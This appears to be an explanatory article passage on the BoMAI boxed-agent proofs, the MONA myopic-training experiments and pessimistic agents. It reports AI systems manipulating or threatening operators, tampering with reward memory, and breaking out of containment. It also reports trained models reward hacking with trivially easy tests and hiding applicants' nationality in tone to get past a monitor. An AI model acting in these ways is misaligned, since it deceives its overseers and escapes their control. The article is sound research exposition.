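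Suppose honest answers earn 0.7 per step, or 14 in an episode of 20 steps. BoMAI could instead spend the episode persuading the operator to do something outside the room that would raise its reward to 1 per step for the next 50 episodes, for a total of 1,000 instead of 700. An agent like AIXI would give up this episode's 14 points for the extra 300. BoMAI ignores reward from later episodes, so it would answer honestly and collect the 14.

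This makes BoMAI indifferent to the outside world, so if two answers earn the same reward and one of them leads to harm after the operator leaves, BoMAI has no reason to choose the other. It also has a reason to influence the operator inside the room. Cohen originally called the agent "benign", but Wei Dai objected that a benign agent wouldn't hack its operator's mind to get the maximum reward. Cohen changed the word to "unambitious", which describes only the agent's lack of interest in outside power.

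The argument so far is about the real room, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room. The safety theorem therefore also needs a special prior that makes BoMAI likely to end up with the right beliefs.

### Planning with one world-model

BoMAI gives every world-model ν a starting weight w(ν) and updates the weights as evidence comes in. At the start of episode i, it takes the single most probable world-model in the light of the whole history so far, h_{<i}:

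$$\hat\nu^{(i)}\in\arg\max_{\nu}\;w(\nu\mid h_{<i})$$

It then follows the policy π* that has the highest expected total reward for this episode according to that world-model:

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(h_{<i})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\big[r_{(i,0)}+r_{(i,1)}+\cdots+r_{(i,m-1)}\big]$$

Here r_{(i,j)} is the reward at step j of episode i, with steps numbered from 0. BoMAI still plans ahead within an episode, so it may ask a question that earns little now if the reply will help it earn more ten steps later.

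In the earlier example with odds of 8 to 1, AIXI went right because the less likely program predicted a reward of 10 there. BoMAI would go left because it ignores the less likely program. It plans as if the more likely program were certain to be correct, so it also assigns no value to finding out which one is. It needs a separate rule for exploring.

### When the mentor takes over

In each episode, BoMAI either plans all the actions itself or asks the mentor for every one. It uses everything it has observed to improve its world-models, but it does not imitate the mentor's choices in the episodes it plans itself.

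Cohen explained in the forum discussion why a human mentor does the exploring. The smarter automatic methods he had considered were unsafe because they put no limit on exploration. An agent using them would eventually have to try killing everyone to check that this didn't produce a high reward, which a sensible mentor would never do.

The probability of a mentor episode depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn from it:

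$$p_i=\min\{1,\;\eta\times \mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

The constant η (eta) is positive, and the designers choose it. IG is the expected information gain. To calculate it, BoMAI considers every pair made up of a world-model and a policy that the mentor might be following. It compares each pair's weight before the mentor episode, w, with the weight it would have afterwards, w′:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w'(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w'(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu,\pi)}\Big]$$

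The expectation averages over everything that BoMAI thinks might happen in the episode. Suppose it already knows how the mentor behaves and has two world-models left, with probabilities of 86% and 14%. If a mentor episode would certainly reveal which one is right, the expected gain is −0.86 ln 0.86 − 0.14 ln 0.14, or about 0.4. With η at 0.5, the mentor has a 20% chance of taking over. Once BoMAI knows which world-model is right, the expected gain is 0 and it stops handing episodes to the mentor. If both world-models predicted the same events whenever the mentor acted, the gain would be 0 from the start, even if all their other predictions differed.

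### Why BoMAI needs the mentor less and less

The first theorem, which Cohen and colleagues call Limited Exploration, concerns the sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes. On average, this sum is finite. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give an explicit bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

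Here μ is the true environment, π^h is the mentor's true policy, and w(μ) and w(π^h) are their starting weights. Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain BoMAI is at the start.

The square appears because a larger information gain makes a mentor episode more likely and also means that BoMAI learns more from it. Since pᵢ is at most η × IGᵢ, pᵢ² is at most η × pᵢ × IGᵢ. Here pᵢ × IGᵢ is what BoMAI expects to learn through the mentor in episode i, so it can't exceed the total BoMAI expects to learn in that episode.

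The total amount BoMAI can learn over its life is also limited. If the weight of the true hypothesis rises from 1/8 to 1/4 and then to 1, the two gains are ln 2 and ln 4, which add up to ln 8. Any other route from 1/8 to 1 has the same total. Averaged over all the hypotheses, the total can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so finite initial uncertainty allows only a finite amount of exploration.

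This average covers every world that BoMAI considers possible. BoMAI may need far more exploration in the real world than in the average one, by a factor of up to 1/(w(π^h) w(μ)), which is why the two weights appear in the bound. Suppose η is 0.5, the entropy is 10, and the true environment and the true mentor policy each start with a weight of 1/1000. The bound is then five million. The expected share of mentor episodes in the first N episodes is therefore at most √(5,000,000/N), which is guaranteed to be below 1% only after 50 billion episodes. The share may fall below 1% much sooner in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

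It also doesn't limit the total number of mentor episodes. If the probability in episode i is 1/i, the squares add up to about 1.64:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64\qquad\text{but}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac1i=\infty$$

(Here π is the ordinary number.) The expected number of mentor episodes would be about 14 in the first million episodes and 28 in the first trillion. It would keep growing forever, so the mentor would always be needed, though the work would become extremely rare.

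Cohen and colleagues write that the result "essentially" means the probability shrinks faster than 1/√i. This is not strictly true, because a finite sum of squares still allows occasional jumps. For example, the probability could be 1/k in episode 10^k and 0 in all the others. The squares would again add up to 1.64, but the probability in the millionth episode would be 1/6, compared with 0.001 for 1/√i. BoMAI may therefore suddenly need the mentor after a very long time without one.

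### Prediction and reward

Two more theorems say that BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually predicts accurately. Let h̄ be a possible course of episode i, and let P with subscript ν and superscript π be the probability that world-model ν gives it when policy π chooses the actions. With probability 1,

$$\lim_{i\to\infty}\max_{\bar h}\Big|P^{\pi}_{\mu}(\bar h\mid h_{<i})-P^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(\bar h\mid h_{<i})\Big|=0\qquad\text{for }\pi=\pi^h\text{ and for }\pi=\pi^*$$

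For BoMAI's own policy, π*, this follows from an earlier result by Hutter. BoMAI acts on its own plans more and more often, so a world-model that mispredicts their consequences keeps losing weight relative to the true one.

Predicting what would happen under the mentor's policy is harder, because BoMAI may hardly ever see the mentor act. The proof shows that while BoMAI's error in these predictions is large, it still has something to learn from a mentor episode, so the exploration probability can't fall to zero. The first theorem requires that probability to fall to zero, so the error must disappear.

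This can take a very long time. If the true hypothesis's weight never falls below z and the error is ε, the proof guarantees an expected gain of at least

$$\tfrac12\,z^3\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\big)^2$$

For z = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this is about 0.00002. With η at 0.5, BoMAI might go about 100,000 episodes before consulting the mentor, despite being badly wrong about what the mentor could achieve. It also can't calculate z, so it can't judge how accurate its predictions are from a low exploration probability.

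The fourth theorem, Human-Level Intelligence, compares BoMAI's expected reward in an episode with what the mentor would get from the same starting point. If π^B is BoMAI's complete behaviour, including the mentor episodes, then with probability 1

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\Big]\ge 0$$

BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than a given margin in only finitely many episodes, however small the margin. Suppose its world-model predicts that the mentor would earn a reward of 12. BoMAI chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it expects at least 12 from its own plan. If each prediction is wrong by at most 0.1, BoMAI earns at least 11.9 and the mentor would earn at most 12.1, so BoMAI falls short by at most 0.2. This maximum shortfall shrinks to zero as the prediction errors shrink to zero.

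This result is asymptotic and doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will be as good as the mentor by any particular time. "Human-level" also depends on who the mentor is, so a mentor who knows nothing about medicine sets a very low standard for medical research.

Because the design includes a human mentor, one could object that BoMAI is intelligent only because the mentor is. Cohen and colleagues answer that one mentor could serve many copies of BoMAI, since each copy consults the mentor less and less often. People could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

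### What Cohen and colleagues expect beyond the proof

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to earn far more reward than any person could. They argue that nobody learns everything they could from what they observe, while BoMAI would make nearly the best possible use of its evidence. With enough relevant data from its operator, BoMAI might propose groundbreaking cancer research, even if the mentor was a poor cancer researcher. Cohen said in the forum discussion that he had not proved this.

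The theorems allow BoMAI to stay at the mentor's level forever. Suppose the mentor always proposes a standard treatment that earns 12, while a new combination would earn 18. BoMAI's world-model might correctly predict 12 for the standard treatment but wrongly predict 5 for the combination. BoMAI would then choose the standard treatment too, and if neither it nor the mentor ever tried the combination, the error could last forever. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano mentioned errors of this kind in the discussion. A prior that favours simple explanations might make such errors unlikely, but showing this would need a separate argument.

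Christiano's larger concern was that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a person but may not be. The theorems are about reward, so superhuman performance could consist partly of superhuman persuasion. Cohen suggested sending in a cancer researcher who would test each proposal outside and come back better able to judge the next one. This could work where a failed test does little harm and is easy to recognize, though the researcher might have to reject many convincing proposals first.

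The 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues describes a variant that rewards useful information more directly. At the end of each episode, the operator states a probability c that some event will happen. BoMAI's score is log c if it happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't. An operator who says 50% gives BoMAI a score of −0.69 either way. If BoMAI's text persuades the operator to say 90%, the score is −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so BoMAI is penalized for misleading the operator. But the variant still needs the sealed room, because otherwise BoMAI would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

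### The assumption and its price

All these theorems assume what Cohen and colleagues call Prior Support, meaning that the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models and the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers. If a model or policy starts with zero weight, evidence cannot raise that weight.

BoMAI can meet this condition by considering every computable world-model and every computable policy, provided that a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate the world. That assumption about physics is weak, but the method requires an enormous amount of computation. Although BoMAI sees only one room, the operator goes home between episodes and comes back with new knowledge, so a fully accurate world-model has to include the world outside. BoMAI must simulate all of it, along with a vast number of alternatives.

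Planning also takes a lot of computation. Even with only 1,000 possible texts at each step, a 20-step episode has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions. Christiano doubted that such a search was a good use of computing power, and bet that an equally large number of people would find something smarter to do. Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the full search with a method that examines only the most promising sequences. He expected even rough early world-models to take BoMAI far beyond human performance.

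Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive search for the best move in a game, which people understood long before they could build AlphaZero. Unlike an approximation of minimax, which only has to play well, an approximation of BoMAI also has to remain unambitious. Cohen agreed that each shortcut would need to be checked to see whether it broke that property.

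## Is the boxed agent proved safe?

The argument for BoMAI's safety is that its rewards are final before the door opens, so nothing outside can improve them. Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The operator's rewards are stored as numbers in the computer's memory, and someone could change those numbers later. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever the memory finally holds. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the memory.

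If nobody has ever altered the memory, the reward the computer stored has always matched the reward the operator typed, so both beliefs fit all of BoMAI's experience, like the two beliefs about the box and the camera in Cohen's later example. Suppose honest answers would earn 14 in an episode of 20 steps, while altering the memory would raise the stored total to 20. An agent with the second belief would prefer to alter the memory if its plan had more than a 70% chance of working, even if failure would earn it no reward.

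Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal influence diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the agent acts on its own world-model.

### A prior that penalises memory

Evidence can't distinguish between these two beliefs, so their starting weights determine which one BoMAI uses to plan. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a lower starting weight to world-models that need a lot of memory during an episode.

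Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. This one reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for its own working memory, a short one with ℓ cells and an unlimited one. It alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it can work only on the short tape, and it must output all the episode's observations and rewards.
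- Between episodes, it can also work on the unlimited tape, but it can't output anything.

The real world fits this structure well. While the door is closed, events in the room depend only on the room, which can be in only finitely many states, so a short tape of some fixed length is enough. The machine can compute what the operator does at home after the episode is over. A world-model in which reward depends on the later contents of the memory still has to output the rewards before the episode ends. It should therefore need more cells on the short tape, because it must first predict there what the operator will do outside and how that will affect the computer.

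The starting weight of a world-model ν with ℓ cells is proportional to a power of β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose:

$$w(\nu)\propto\beta^{\ell}$$

Suppose the world-model about stored rewards needs ten more cells than the one about typed rewards, and the prior otherwise treats them equally. The stored-rewards model's weight is then smaller by a factor of 1,024 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of 10¹⁰ if β is 0.1. The two make the same predictions, so the ratio never changes. A larger world-model that predicted better could still overcome the factor of 1,024, for example by giving twice the probability to each of 11 observations.

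An earlier version used a prior that penalised computing time instead, and it needed an "amnesia antechamber" to make the operator forget the episode. The version published in February 2020 replaced that prior and no longer needed the chamber, according to Cohen's notes on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*.

### The theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on events outside the box caused by the same episode's actions. The number the operator types is such a feature, but the final contents of the memory are not. The rewards match the feature if they have the same probabilities as it for every possible sequence of actions. An agent that plans with a benign world-model is in effect maximising that feature, so it has no reason to seek power outside the box.

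The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any world-model that predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour accurately enough but isn't benign needs more cells on the short tape than the true world-model μ. The accuracy condition is strict, because the model's probability for any future event, however distant, may differ from the true probability by at most some small ε.

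Lemma 1 says that if β is small enough, BoMAI will probably stop choosing world-models that need more cells than μ:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\,\inf_{\pi}\,P^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\big]=1$$

The proof combines all the larger world-models into a single model. If μ starts with 1,000 times the combined model's weight, the chance that the combined model's weight will keep overtaking μ's forever is at most 1 in 1,000. A smaller β increases μ's starting weight relative to the combined model's.

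The Eventual Benignity theorem then follows in three steps. BoMAI's chosen world-model becomes accurate in the end, by an earlier result of Hutter's. By Lemma 1, it probably also needs no more cells than μ in the end. By the assumption, an accurate world-model that small is benign. Therefore

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\,P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1$$

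The designers fix β at the start, and it doesn't shrink while BoMAI runs. The limit in β means that they can make the risk of failure as low as they like by choosing a small enough β, but the theorem doesn't guarantee zero risk for any particular β.

The proof doesn't give a value for β either, because the right value depends on the unknown true world. Suppose the rest of the prior gives the true program a weight of 2^(−1000). To give μ 1,000 times the combined weight of all larger world-models, β must be about 2^(−1010). Each extra cell a world-model uses then takes 1,010 bits of evidence to offset. If an accurate world-model needs a million more cells than a crude one, it has to predict about a billion bits better before BoMAI adopts it. A larger β might be safe too, but the proof doesn't show this.

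Cohen suggested in the forum discussion that designers could start with a very small penalty parameter, which would make BoMAI useless but harmless, and increase it gradually. A reader objected that the designers wouldn't know where the safe range ended. The exchange was about the older prior, but the difficulty is the same.

### How plausible is the assumption?

Cohen and colleagues offer a little evidence from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public list of programs that had learned simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the programs with above-median results. They measured memory roughly, by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables describing the task. The width was 20 for the task with two variables, and 400 and 1,600 for the two tasks with 24.

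This is weak support for the assumption. Two tasks of the same size differed fourfold, and a programmer can easily make a network wider than the task requires. Several of the networks, such as those trained with Q-learning, estimate future reward instead of predicting the environment. A trend is also not enough to establish the assumption, because a single accurate but harmful world-model that fitted on a short enough tape would make it false. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the data show researchers can test the assumption.

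Readers of the forum post found two ways a harmful world-model might save resources. They were criticising the older assumption about computing time, but both ideas also apply to memory.

A world-model might save some of the work of simulating the outside world by reusing the operator's own thinking. An operator judging a business plan imagines what will happen if someone carries it out. A world-model has to predict those thoughts to predict the reward, so it may already contain part of a simulation of the outside world. Cohen answered that an operator imagines far less of the future than an accurate world-model needs to simulate, so this would save only part of the work.

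The other is to be wrong about actions that BoMAI never takes. The accuracy condition covers only BoMAI's actual behaviour. A world-model could therefore predict a reward of 0 for most other actions without simulating them, and use the resources this frees to favour actions with particular effects outside. Cohen replied that his assumption ruled out such world-models unless they were benign. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the assumption should be true.

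### Before the limit

Even if the assumption holds, BoMAI may plan with dangerous world-models in any finite number of episodes, and one such episode could cause a catastrophe. A reader asked how long the dangerous period might last, but Cohen hadn't worked out a bound.

Christiano argued that a guarantee about BoMAI's behavior in the limit doesn't require a special prior. Whenever BoMAI acts on the belief about stored rewards, the two beliefs predict different results, so the wrong one loses weight and BoMAI can act on it only finitely often. Cohen replied that he wanted BoMAI to become safe without trying anything dangerous first. Christiano doubted that the design achieved this, because many things besides the memory could cause similar problems.

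Christiano's argument also assumes, as the theorem does, that nobody has tampered with the computer, so every attempt must fail. If an early attempt succeeded, the altered record would support the wrong belief.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to be unambitious long before the theorem guarantees it. They think it would quickly learn, especially during mentor episodes, that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that this would happen well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for most plans, but the argument doesn't address the computer's memory. The zeros that the computer records when the operator leaves early are stored rewards too, and BoMAI could still believe that someone might change them later.

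Cohen also considered letting the mentor choose all the actions for a long time at the start. This would help only partly, because BoMAI can't check its predictions about its own plans until it acts on them. He thought BoMAI would have to be confused to be dangerous in this period, and he couldn't think of a plausible world-model that would cause harm. He gave little weight to his failure to think of one, since it had taken him months to notice the problem with the memory.

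Wei Dai and Christiano suggested that a world-model could be a short program that simulates a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone is using their universe's output to make predictions. They could predict BoMAI's observations accurately until theirs was the most probable world-model, then give false predictions that led BoMAI to print something harmful. A program that directly specifies a fast way to predict people might be very long. The program that simulates these beings might be shorter, because they could discover such a method through science.

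Cohen mainly replied that the beings' program would have to make the same predictions as an honest one and also decide when to deceive, which would make it slower. Christiano thought the beings might find ways to run their predictions at almost full speed. For the first version of the prior, Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that such world-models would come to dominate, a chance he considered very high.

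The later prior may not solve this problem, because it penalises only the memory used during episodes. The beings could think between episodes without penalty and leave a compact set of predictions on the short tape. If those predictions took up no more cells than an honest world-model, the Space Requirements Assumption would be false.

### The operator and the room

Even with a benign world-model, BoMAI can gain from manipulating the operator. One reader argued that it would therefore never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than most tasks, and suggested adding a second person who would watch the operator and could set the rewards to 0. The reader objected that the harder the operator is to manipulate, the more BoMAI might gain from other ways to get reward, such as breaking out of the room.

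Cohen thought designers could improve their defences by trial and error, because a deceived operator isn't a catastrophe. They could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would choose the counter-argument for sounding convincing too, so the operators would also need an argument against that one. If every statement had three possible objections, five rounds would produce 243 chains of argument.

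Wei Dai also doubted that manipulation would stay harmless. He thought it over 90% likely that, if episodes were long enough, BoMAI's best strategy would be hypnosis or something similar, such as teaching the operator a world view that justified generous rewards. The operator might take that world view home and spread it. He worried that bad but very persuasive ideas could permanently limit what humanity achieves. He also worried that blocking one form of manipulation after another would give BoMAI more chances to find a catastrophic one.

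Cohen agreed that BoMAI might make its operators devoted to it, but thought a catastrophe unlikely if nothing was aiming for one. He compared this risk to the fear that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which he thought people had been right to consider. But even without aiming for a catastrophe, BoMAI would aim to be persuasive, and persuasive ideas tend to spread, so the harm Wei Dai described would be less of a coincidence than Cohen's reply suggests.

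This is also why Cohen stopped calling the agent "benign". Wei Dai had proposed "unambitious", and Cohen added "asymptotically" because he had proved the property only in the limit, though he suspected it held for BoMAI's whole lifetime. The paper keeps "benign" only as a technical term for world-models.

BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the box unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could act only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing once outside. But the operator has to go home and live a normal life, and might carry out BoMAI's plan without knowing it. Cohen and colleagues also argue that BoMAI could probably make more believable threats than one of global catastrophe. This suggests the harm would be limited, though threats might still be common.

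All these replies assume that the room is sealed. Cohen and colleagues considered even neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. A human body blocks slightly more of them than air does, so an operator could in theory send signals by moving around, but a person blocks only about one neutrino every few years. One reader objected that a proof that no signal can escape relies on current physics, and a superintelligent machine might know better physics. Cohen replied that people could still be very confident that someone with a limited supply of energy has no unknown way to send a signal. If the room did leak, an accurate world-model might have to represent outside events during the episode. The true world-model might then not be benign, so the theorem's assumption could fail.

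Christiano's doubts about BoMAI's use of computing power also affect the proof. He argued that if BoMAI becomes safe only when it uses an impossibly large world-model, people can learn little from the limit about any agent they could run. Cohen didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on such a large world-model, but had only an informal argument. Another reader expected owners to remove the safeguards to compete with rivals, and Cohen answered that they wouldn't if they believed this would wipe out humanity. He had no answer to the concern that BoMAI's simulations of people might contain a great deal of suffering, which nothing in the design prevents.

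### Short-sighted training in practice

Nobody can run BoMAI, but researchers have tried short-sighted training on ordinary AI systems. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), tests a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method doesn't approximate BoMAI or need a sealed room, though the paper's acknowledgements mention helpful conversations with Everitt about causal influence diagrams.

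The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action earns its reward only by making a later hack possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA trains the agent to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Suppose an action that prepares a hack earns 0.2 now, including approval, and leads to a reward of 1 later, while an honest action earns 0.5 now, including approval, and leads to 0.4 later. Ordinary training adds the immediate and later figures and so favours the hack, by 1.2 to 0.9, while MONA uses only the immediate figures and favours the honest action, by 0.5 to 0.2. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose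 steps the overseer considers sensible.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so it earned high rewards with bad code. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

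In the second setting, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Despite this, the ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in the applications changed that model's decisions but not the MONA model's. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality.

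The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this. An ordinary planner pushed one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole, earning two rewards instead of one. The MONA agent did the task as intended. This is the easiest of the three results, because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the right thing. In the other two settings, both methods received the same rewards, so the difference between them came from the short horizon.

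How the overseer decides what to approve is just as important. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval. The agent then learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary, and the hacking returned. So approval has to depend on what the overseer expects an action to do, not on its actual results.

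This restriction can make MONA miss good strategies that the overseer can't understand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that experts took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably not have found it. The three experiments include no such strategy, so they don't measure how much performance MONA would lose. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to be useful mainly for far more capable systems and advised against using it on the systems of early 2025.

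MONA also shares BoMAI's main weakness. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, just as BoMAI has a reason to mislead its operator during an episode. It can also cheat in a single step, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Like the designs of Everitt and his colleagues, MONA removes only the incentives that training creates.

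Small experiments in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, suggest that good approval may be hard to produce. Heath repeated the grid experiment but replaced the ideal approval with approval from a trained model. The best version never hacked the camera in the tests, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little optimisation. An agent that rarely does the task as intended may also not be capable enough to discover the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

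## Can caution or imitation make a powerful agent safe?

BoMAI works in a sealed room and ignores everything after the current episode. An agent that ran a company or a long research project would have to plan much further ahead and act in the outside world, where some mistakes are fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if such an agent explores enough to become optimal in every possible world, it will eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself.

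### Trying everything, including the fatal things

The theorem is about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, such an agent's expected reward approaches the best available from its current position, so past mistakes don't count against it. One example is Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more when it expects to learn more.

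For any agent of this kind, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that no recognisable opportunity to cause it keeps coming back. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated once it can no longer cause it. They reason that a person normally has many ways to end their own life, so someone who had none would have lost most of their abilities.

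The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose the agent has jumped off a ledge three times and decides never to do it again. It can't rule out a world that has looked exactly the same so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the fourth jump. That world is computable, so the agent has to do well there too, which means jumping again. The same argument applies after every later jump. The agent therefore tries every plan again and again in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one plan has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of survival is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

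One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful. AIXI can also choose to leave a possibility untested. In a simplified example, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring for good.

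The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, and it doesn't predict when the agents it does apply to will come to harm. It matters because it rules out a goal that designers might otherwise have set. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier situation, so no mistake is permanent.

Cohen and colleagues propose a less ambitious agent called Mentee. Like BoMAI, it leaves exploration to a mentor, but it plans further ahead. In the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor would, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They tested a simplified version on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on about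 7% of steps and earned more on average than Inq, two other exploring agents and the mentor.

However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own plans, it maximises expected reward like AIXI, so it can still enter a trap it has misjudged.

### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is also cautious about its own plans. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the smallest number of top models that together cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

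$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here 𝓜^β is the set of models the agent has kept, and V is the expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has three world-models and must choose between a familiar action and a new one.

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
|---|---|---|---|
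| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that averages over all three models expects 0.57 from the familiar action and 0.805 from the new one, so it chooses the new one. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only A and B, which cover 95% of its belief. The worst case is 0.5 for the familiar action and 0.7 for the new one, so it also chooses the new action. With β at 0.97, it must also keep C, which lowers the new action's worst case to 0, so it chooses the familiar action.

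A pessimistic agent tends to avoid anything new, so this one also needs a mentor. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks if that amount exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. Suppose β is 0.97, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and it picks A, where the mentor would earn 0.8. The agent then asks only if the margin is below 0.3, which has a probability of 15% if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If even its best action has a worst case of 0, it always asks.

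Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking tends to zero. Both results are asymptotic, but their safety theorem covers the agent's whole life. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own choosing is at least

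$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the starting weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a second world-model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models fit the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c_E. If β is high enough, the second model always remains in the group the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

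Nobody has to describe the catastrophe to the agent or even think of it, but the designers must include the true world among the agent's models and choose a suitable β, which may have to be extremely high. If c_E and w(μ) are both 1/1000, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Such an agent takes a great many improbable disasters seriously. It also treats a first cure the same way as a first catastrophe, because both are unprecedented.

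Another of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows a weakness in the guarantee. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer who suspects a bias will eventually become 99% sure of it. They use this to show that a pessimistic agent is not an imitator. But the observer's becoming sure is also an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not choose the action that causes it. The event still happens, so the mentor's own toss must usually be the last step. An agent could similarly bring the world close to a disaster that an unsuspecting mentor then sets off.

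Pessimism might also prevent reward tampering. In Cohen's later example of the box and the camera, a pessimistic agent that takes seriously both ideas about the source of its reward expects to gain nothing, in the worst case, by covering the camera. Cohen and Hutter made a similar informal argument in 2020. They warned that a reassuring argument needs more rigour than a worrying one, and didn't claim to have settled the matter.

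Nobody can run this agent with a rich set of world-models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its caution, but they don't test any in the paper.

### Copying a person, and asking when unsure

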